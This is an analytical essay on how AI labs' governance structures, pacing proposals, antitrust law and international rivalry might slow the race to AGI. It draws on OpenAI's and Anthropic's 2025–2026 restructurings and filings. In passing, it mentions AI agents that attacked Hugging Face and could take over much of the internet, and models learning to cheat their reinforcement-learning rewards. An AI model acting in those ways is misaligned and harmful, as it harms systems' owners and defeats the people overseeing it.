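OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is ahead and close to AGI would remove much of the danger if labs could rely on it. Two labs that made this promise and trusted each other would have no reason to rush at the end. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is safety-conscious, how close it is and whether it is ahead. The last condition is a serious weakness when the leaders are nearly level, because each can honestly believe that it is ahead and that the other should stop.

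Siegler noted that by September 2026 OpenAI's president was welcoming reporters to "the AGI era", which makes it hard to argue that nobody is close to AGI. Yet OpenAI was competing with Anthropic as hard as ever. OpenAI could say that it was ahead, or that Anthropic did not qualify, and no court or regulator has any obvious power to contradict it.

OpenAI came closest to acting on its charter's promise during the 2023 crisis. According to press reports, its board asked Dario Amodei whether he would replace Altman and merge OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. A merger would have left one fewer competitor, but the directors were urgently looking for a chief executive, so they may not have had the charter in mind.

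### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a conventional public benefit corporation. The non-profit would have received shares but lost control. Investors wanted the change. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

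The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have sued to stop the plan. After talks with both, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. The attorneys general allowed the revised plan to proceed that October, on several conditions.

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
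- On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may observe the company's board but may not sit on it.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

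The second condition is stricter than ordinary public benefit law, which only requires directors to balance the two. But most of the people who apply it both supervise the company for the Foundation and run it, because the two boards began with nearly the same directors. OpenAI had a year to find at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who did not also sit on the company's board. If the committee stopped a release, that would be good evidence that its power is real. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 does not provide that evidence, because OpenAI attributed it to its own safety framework.

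OpenAI also abolished the profit caps. The Foundation instead received about 26% of the company's shares and a right to more if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The two arrangements divide the money in the invented example above as follows, ignoring that right.

| Total paid out | Non-profit's share with the cap | Non-profit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | $0 | $2.1 billion |
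| $13.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| $40 billion | $30 billion | $10.4 billion |
| $1 trillion | $990 billion | $260 billion |

Once total payouts exceed the cap by about 35%, the non-profit would have done better under the old rules. It gave up most of the money it would have received in the outcome OpenAI was founded to prepare for, in exchange for more money if success is modest. OpenAI could reply that investors who could keep only 1% of the proceeds in the bottom row would not have paid for the computers needed to get there. That may be true, but then the cap was always unlikely to last until payouts were large enough to reach it.

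Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued to undo the change, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had used a charity for private gain. In May 2026, a jury rejected his $150 billion claim, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The attorneys general had already obtained more by negotiating. Unlike Musk, they had no competing AI company to promote, and OpenAI needed their consent to complete the deal.

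### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), trustees with no financial interest in the company elect a majority of its directors through a single special share that pays nothing. Anthropic has no controlling charity.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees and an empty fifth seat. The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank. None is known mainly for work on AI safety. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised this concern earlier, after the two safety experts among the original trustees had left. Mowshowitz likewise thinks the trust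 looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Trustees need to know when the company's reassurances are inadequate, which is harder for people from other fields, though they don't need to be able to test a model themselves.

The trust has also been slow to use its main power. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in early October that the trust could choose four of seven directors but had filled only three of those seats. The fourth had been empty since its holder resigned in May. For at least four months, the board therefore lacked the trust-elected majority meant to check the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It had three trust-elected directors and three others, and Amodei could normally break a tied vote.

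A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which Anthropic's advisers published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Critics replied that a check on stockholders is weak if stockholders can remove it. Anthropic's defenders pointed out that Amazon and Google, its largest corporate backers, held no voting shares and so would not count toward that majority.

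After Anthropic's stock market listing, the critics have a different worry, which is that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees agree. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as allowing this. If he is right, Anthropic's founders and employees would have a legal right that OpenAI's managers and staff lacked when they defeated their board in 2023. Some power to overrule the trust is reasonable, because trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or worse, but it would be safer to give that power to people whom the trust is not supposed to restrain.

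Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. Under the certificate of incorporation that loops examined, the trust's power is more limited. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trust can then act through the directors it has elected.

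The trust has not overruled Anthropic's managers in any publicly known case. In February 2026, it did not stop them from dropping the commitment to pause, though the trustees may have agreed with that decision. The same month, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The refusal endangered a good deal of revenue. But Amodei announced it himself, so it is evidence of what Anthropic's executives will do willingly, and little evidence of whether the trust could make reluctant executives do the same.

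### Selling shares without selling control

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above the expected range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Those proceeds exclude the banks' option on another 147 million shares.

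The buyers got about 6% of the company and almost no say in it. Lichtenberg explains that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. According to the filing, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

Such arrangements are common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple share classes have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founders of unusually promising companies are in the best position to demand control, so this doesn't show that founder control improves performance.

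Founder control protects Anthropic from impatient shareholders, but it protects the mission only as long as the founders want to pursue it. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which reduces the temptation to put profit ahead of the mission but doesn't remove it, since each would still keep about $4 billion.

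The special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic's directors would then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, so a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board at once. The report also says Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. Most listed companies have to fill that committee with independent directors.

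Funders can put pressure on a company without having voting rights. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that documents filed with Anthropic's registration statement allow Google to tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons and missed a target, it could lose money it had planned to spend on chips. Interest on the $42 billion of notes accumulates instead of falling due in cash. On the full amount, the first year's interest would be about $3.8 billion, and a clause about benefiting humanity does not excuse a company from its debts.

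### What Anthropic tells investors

The cover page of Anthropic's filing informs investors of the company's duty to balance profit with the public interest. But Mowshowitz thinks the rest of the document plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. In his reading, the filing mentions existential risk only briefly. The core of the business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The filing's only commitment on slowing down is to the outside evaluators that Amodei had already promised.

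In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) makes the related complaint that the filing says little about risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus written for the public. This is really an objection to securities law, since a prospectus exists to warn people who might buy the shares. It is still fair, because Anthropic's lawyers have described in great detail how AI might hurt investors, who can choose whether to take the risk, while the public has no such choice.

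Karpf took Anthropic's decision to go public as a sign that Amodei puts commercial ambition ahead of safety. The listing alone is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic raised the money while giving up almost no control. The revenue targets and the plan to automate AI research are better evidence, because they give the company reasons to hurry that its founders cannot remove just by voting.

OpenAI's plans are harder to examine because its filing is confidential. Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI announced the filing on 8 June 2026 without deciding when to list. The public can't yet compare how OpenAI describes its mission to investors with what it promised the attorneys general. Chen (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't file for IPO this year* that Altman said in September that OpenAI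 would not list in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public".

*OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) links the delay to OpenAI's IPO with worries about safety, but money may have mattered as much. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has since cut its target for a private funding round from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it had expected.

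### The case for taking the money

OpenAI's early history is the best argument for commercial funding. Its backers pledged $1 billion in 2015, but the non-profit received only about $130 million in donations, which would not pay for a single large training run today. If OpenAI had remained a charity, it would probably have kept its principles but had little influence on how anyone built AGI. A lab without powerful models also can't study how they fail, and governments have less reason to consult it.

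Money can also make a lab more independent. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it before the listing, and that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. A company in that position could postpone a product for several months without asking investors for more money. Anthropic has also put about 5% of its shares, worth roughly $70 billion at the offer price, into a fund for public benefit, more than all but a few charities have ever had.

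But Anthropic has promised to buy far more computing power than it can yet afford. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. At that rate, it would need about 12 years of revenue to cover its roughly $800 billion in commitments, before salaries. It can meet them only if it keeps growing quickly. It has enough cash for a short delay, but a long one would be very expensive because of these commitments.

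Safe Superintelligence has tried to raise capital without taking on customers. It raised $1 billion in 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. In November 2025, it still had no product, but Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan to go straight to superintelligence might change. He said that development might take a long time, and that it might be valuable for people to see powerful AI in use before the final version arrived. Neither reason is about revenue, though a founder whose investors were losing patience could give the same ones. No outside body can hold the company to its original plan, and the $3 billion it raised is small compared with what its larger rivals spend.

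### Which devices have constrained a decision

Supervision of charities by state attorneys general has the clearest record of protecting a safety mission. In 2025, it stopped OpenAI from ending its non-profit's control, even though the company's managers and investors wanted the change. The non-profit's board used its own power in 2023 to remove the chief executive, but he returned five days later.

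OpenAI abolished the profit cap before it limited anyone's return. The stop-and-assist promise has never taken effect, and OpenAI can always argue that it doesn't apply. No known decision by Anthropic or OpenAI has depended on a lawsuit over public benefit status. The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee have stronger powers, but neither has yet publicly used them to stop something that would have made money.

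One success is little to generalise from, but the attorneys general differed from the other enforcers in ways that probably mattered. They owned no shares, could not be hired away, and could go to court. A lab's founders, staff and investors can renegotiate almost any promise they have made to one another, as they repeatedly did at OpenAI.

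## Slowing the race by agreement, regulation or public projects

A lab that keeps its safety mission can slow only itself, so slowing the race requires several labs to hold back at about the same time. They might do so voluntarily if each sees an advantage in it, or governments might have to require it. Other proposals would change the race by sharing the gains from AGI or handing the work to a public project.

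### When firms hold back on their own

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can never start again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops that assumption and lets two firms change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed).

A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can occur, at a hazard rate λ, only while the better of the two firms' technologies is above the threshold. If development pauses during that time, the danger remains until the threshold catches up with the existing technology.

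A firm's profit at any moment is e^(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. The number α sets how much a firm gains from its own progress, and the smaller number β sets how much it loses from its rival's. If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both keep level with the safety threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow more slowly, at *g*(α − β).

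In the simplest case, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Racing together then gains the firms (1 − *g*)(α − β) in growth and exposes them to the hazard λ, so both prefer pacing when

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

When the hazard is lower than this, pacing fails. A firm that races while its rival holds back earns at least as much as it would if both raced, because a slower rival takes less from it.

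The second cutoff concerns a firm that is slightly ahead of a rival that will never slow down. By dropping to the speed of safety progress, it can avoid the danger until the rival catches up. The rival's progress is the same either way, so the firm gives up (1 − *g*)α in growth, and slowing down pays only when

λ > (1 − *g*)α.

In one example, Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.

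| Hazard above the safety threshold | Strategies that are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like an assurance game. In the example, the hazard rises with distance but has the same effect on a race as a constant hazard of 0.9. Two firms that are level would each get about 16% more from pacing forever than from racing forever. But a firm that is slightly ahead and slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 1.5% less than it would by racing straight away, so it slows down only if it expects its rival to do the same. The threat to race forever after any breach can be enough to keep both firms pacing.

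"Low" risk here means low compared with the growth in profits. At a constant hazard of 0.4, the firms would still race, even though the chance of disaster within one period is about 33%. They count only their own lost profits when weighing that risk, which is a good reason not to let them set the pace, even if they are perfectly rational.

Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If *g* is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that keep level with safety then give up little growth. Funding alignment research could therefore slow the race as well as make each model safer. When technology is already far above the threshold, firms do better by racing even when the alternative is the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. Firms that put off restraint may therefore find later that it is no longer worthwhile.

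### Hidden progress

Labs can see one another's products but not the models they keep for internal use. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, and assume that rivals learn of the model only at deployment. A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lead that its rival cannot undo by responding later.

With a constant hazard, the numbers above and a discount rate of 3, their formulas imply that pacing can survive a delay of up to about 0.2 periods when the hazard is 0.7 and 0.6 periods when it is 0.9. If a period were a year, those limits would be about ten weeks and seven months. When the hazard is below 0.5, no delay is short enough for pacing to survive, and when it is 1 or higher, pacing can survive any delay. Mutual racing also remains a Nash equilibrium at every hazard, because a firm that slows down while level with a racing rival loses ground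 without making the frontier any safer.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator such as METR. But in their earlier model, faster news sometimes led suspicious firms to wait for each other to stop first, which is a reason for some caution. An evaluator also helps rivals trust one another only if they learn what it finds. Reports that stay inside a lab can improve that lab's safety, but they don't shorten the delay in the model.

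### Amodei's three steps

Fudenberg and Koh cite a July 2026 statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. In September, Dario Amodei set out his own plan for pacing, by which he means giving companies time to align and safeguard each model, with outside confirmation that they have done so, but not halting training. He thought that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

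His first step is to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to each frontier lab. They would examine training methods as well as finished models, report incidents, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. His precedent is bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. He says Anthropic's own risk reports run to hundreds of pages but admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

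The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The third is for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic had committed to the first step, and in October it agreed to an assessment by METR, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). METR reported the following month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The arrangement has already revealed some progress that rivals and regulators could not have worked out from Anthropic's products.

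### From promises to a law

On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel with five principles for legislation. Under these principles, companies would have to assess risks, accept tests and audits, allow evaluators to be embedded in them, keep to a limit on how fast AI improves AI, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.

The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that, under the testing principle, a government could block a training run inside a company as well as a public release. That would come close to requiring a licence to train, and Parekh considers it the most far-reaching idea in the essay. Amodei earlier suggested capping the computing power that labs use for capabilities research. He now prefers ability thresholds that a model may pass only with matching safeguards, because a company can then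 move faster by becoming safer.

The speed limit is a waiting period during which a lab may not use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, as an experiment it may extend. If a lab normally took 90 days to get from one frontier model to the next (an invented figure), a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 16%, and the recommended wait by up to 67–100%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. Anthropic is therefore testing the idea without slowing itself much.

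Anthropic gave up more with its other step, which was to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times, this freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay.

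According to Parekh, OpenAI disclosed the same day that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. The two companies' delays could mean that they had begun to match each other's pace, or that each was repairing its own security. The evidence of mutual restraint would be stronger if one company publicly tied its delay to the other's, or resumed at full speed because the other had.

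Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as adding that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April would have given developers that kind of protection.

A federal law might still be some way off. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. But it would need the signature of a president whose administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised this preference in September.

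### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

A few hours after Amodei's sequel, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed people in intelligence. A lab would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold of ability.

Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if someone independent decides when the safeguards are good enough, because a lab with poor safeguards would then have to stop. But Parekh notes that OpenAI names no government role, waiting period or enforcement. Under the current proposal, each lab could raise its own limit whenever it wanted.

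Any shared limit also needs a shared measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had chosen each word from four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, which they call the loss.

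Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures even though they help competitors see where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better measure for pacing than computing power alone. Labs keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so a cap on chips would not limit much of their progress. A cap on perplexity would cover those gains when they improve a model's prediction of text.

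Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it ignores everything the model learns later, in reinforcement learning. Labs could easily game it. A cap would also push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to earn its rewards by cheating.

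In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would escape such a cap. Ivanov compared models with downloadable weights that predicted text equally well but were released at different times. Their scores on Epoch AI's index of abilities rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held at the leading labs, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Researchers would then have nearly twice as long to prepare for each new level of ability, which is a large benefit even though the measure is flawed. But labs would work harder on everything the cap left out, so the true benefit would probably be smaller.

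### The White House Accord

On 29 September, before either company's November proposals, President Trump and the heads of six AI firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The signatories called it "morally binding" (*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, webindia123, 2026), but it creates no legal duties.

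Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This is a fair summary, since the agreement sets no limit on speed. Still, audits might expose hidden progress, and Amodei says the Accord encourages the rest of the industry to take steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

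The proposals differ most in who could stop a company that ignored them.

| Measure | Who is bound | Who checks | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluators and 14-day wait | Anthropic, by its own promise | Embedded evaluators | They can report it |
| Amodei's proposed law | All frontier labs within its reach | A public agency or testers it licenses | The agency could block training or release |
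| OpenAI's common limits | Labs that choose to adopt them | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| White House Accord | The six firms that signed | Company staff, auditors and boards | No legal penalty |

### What antitrust law forbids

American antitrust law is an obstacle to companies that want to slow down together. The main statute, the Sherman Act, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally treat an agreement that only restricts output as illegal in itself, without asking whether it did any harm. If three labs agreed not to release a stronger model before next June, a customer or a state could argue that this was such an agreement.

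A safety motive may not protect AI labs that agree to slow down from antitrust law. In 1978, an engineers' society argued before the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed structures. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI labs could argue that their agreement is different because it would concern the dangerous product directly rather than its price, but few lawyers would want to rely on that argument.

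Labs have more freedom when they act separately. Anthropic can delay its own model and announce the delay, and OpenAI can then decide by itself to slow down too, because American law generally does not punish rivals for similar behaviour without an agreement. The restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model can arise in this way. Economists call this mechanism tacit collusion, and usually study it because it lets firms keep prices high. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones that labs would adopt individually, which should make them easier to defend, though a court might still find an agreement if the labs had settled the numbers among themselves. Labs can also lobby together for a law that binds them all.

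Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A voluntary accord does not provide that support, even if the president attends the signing, because a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act. Congress could exempt specified safety agreements, or an agency could set the limits itself, so that the companies would not need an agreement with each other. A narrow exemption would have to let companies agree to delays for named safety tests without letting them discuss prices or divide up customers.

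Mergers would reduce the number of competing firms more permanently. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, fewer and better-funded firms can produce a safer AGI. But American law also bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a merger of two leading labs would be an obvious one to challenge. Regulators would be right to ask for strong evidence that the merger would improve safety, since that benefit is theoretical and customers would certainly lose a supplier.

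### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is a company's promise, made before anyone knows who will win the race, to give away part of any enormous profit it makes from AI. If winning is worth less, firms might be less willing to take risks to win. Whether this works depends on who gets the money.

In Armstrong and colleagues' simplest model, two bitter rivals with μ = 1 face a 50% risk of disaster. Suppose the winner must give a quarter of its prize to a charity that neither firm cares about. The risk stays at 50%. The promise reduces what a firm gains by winning, but it reduces what the firm would lose in a disaster by the same proportion. Now suppose the winner must give a share *t* of the prize to the loser. Each firm's equilibrium safety level becomes

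*s* = (1 − *t*) / (2(1 − 2*t*)).

If *t* is a quarter, *s* is 0.75 and the risk falls to 25%. If *t* is a third, both firms choose total safety. So a windfall clause can slow a race when losers benefit from it or care about the causes it supports.

A deal in which the winner pays its competitors looks even more like collusion than a joint delay does. Payments to the public are easier to defend legally and could be a fair way to share the benefits of AGI, but they may do little to slow the race. A company can also renegotiate a promise to pay long before it has any windfall to share, as OpenAI did when it abolished its profit cap. A tax on very large profits would be harder to escape and would also bind firms that never made such a promise.

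### Public and international projects

Governments could also build AGI themselves, alone or together. A public laboratory has no shareholders expecting returns. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a safety-first public project could also make private firms more careful. An international laboratory might also remove rivalry between its member states.

Supporters of an international AI project often point to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where many countries have shared expensive equipment since the 1950s. But being first to detect a particle gives a country no power over the others, so nuclear energy is a closer comparison. In 1946, the United States proposed an international authority to control the most dangerous nuclear materials and plants. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place. It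 tested its own bomb in 1949. A country that leads in AI could face the same problem, since other countries would want it to give up its lead before they accepted inspections.

A single project would also concentrate power. Today, a customer who distrusts one lab can use another, and a researcher who thinks a project is reckless can resign and join a competitor. If one organisation built the only AGI, its leaders could use it against political opponents, and outsiders would have no comparable system for checking the organisation's claims. Several governments could share control, but they would have to agree on what the system should do, and the government that hosted the computers could still seize them.

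Having a body that inspects AI systems but doesn't build them would avoid some of this. *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, an essay on the Toda Peace Institute's website, argues against leaving AI governance to democratic countries alone. It proposes a United Nations process on verification, and a body with broad international legitimacy that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Such a body would not need to own an AGI, but it would need access to data centres in rival countries. Governments usually take years to negotiate such inspections, while models improve greatly within months.

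### Would limits protect the leaders?

Fudenberg and Koh mention critics, including the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Dave Karpf has a related worry about Amodei's plan. He agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom and wants regulation, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly under the guidance of Amodei, whose company is winning and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market.

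How much a limit protects the leading lab depends on the limit's design. If a rule stops every lab at the same level of ability, the leader has to wait while others catch up. The leader gives up its advantage this way in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. Expensive audits can instead protect the leader, because Anthropic can spread the cost over billions of dollars in revenue, while a start-up with one promising model may not be able to pay. Applying the requirements only to models near the frontier would spare most small companies, but not one that was about to challenge the leaders.

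Legislators can therefore answer part of the objection, but not all of it, by letting an independent agency set the thresholds and by funding tests of small developers' models with a levy on large ones. If the danger comes partly from having too many competitors, as several race models imply, then a rule that makes it harder to enter the race improves safety by limiting competition, which also hurts customers.

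### Rivals in China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's objection, that the United States cannot pause because China would not, applies to every measure that covers only the United States. An example with invented figures shows how strong the objection is. Suppose American labs are 12 months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese labs continue at full speed. The gap closes by half a month every month, so the lead lasts 24 months. In that time the American labs make the progress they would have made in 12 months at full speed, which gives safety researchers 12 extra months. Slowing down more sharply would use up the lead sooner but give researchers the same 12 extra months.

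The United States can therefore slow down for only about as long as its lead over China, unless China slows down too. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. He also says that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, which can be true only if something holds China back as well. He proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement on safety. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The chip restrictions and the safety agreement may conflict, since Chinese leaders could see the agreement as another attempt to keep them behind. Still, Amodei notes that the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not slow either country's progress, but it would give the two governments some practice in sharing information that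 each would rather hide.

*Against racing to AGI*, the 2025 paper that disputes whether the race is winner-takes-all, answers the objection more directly by arguing that racing is not in a powerful country's own interest. A race leaves safety researchers too little time and could make nuclear war more likely, because a state that expects to lose everything has a reason to attack before its rival finishes. The benefits of winning are also doubtful, since a country with nuclear weapons could still deter one with a better AI. The paper favours cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence.

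This reply is persuasive against the claim that a country must race whatever the danger. It is less persuasive if leaders believe that even a short lead in AGI would let a rival disable their weapons, and nobody can yet show that they are wrong. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, two governments that both fear a disaster could hold back without trusting each other's intentions, provided each could see the other's progress soon enough to respond. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals to enforce such restraint by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. That threat might deter a secret race, but a false report of one could start a war. Reliable inspection would make both secret races and false reports less likely, and the two countries could begin developing it before they agree on any limit.
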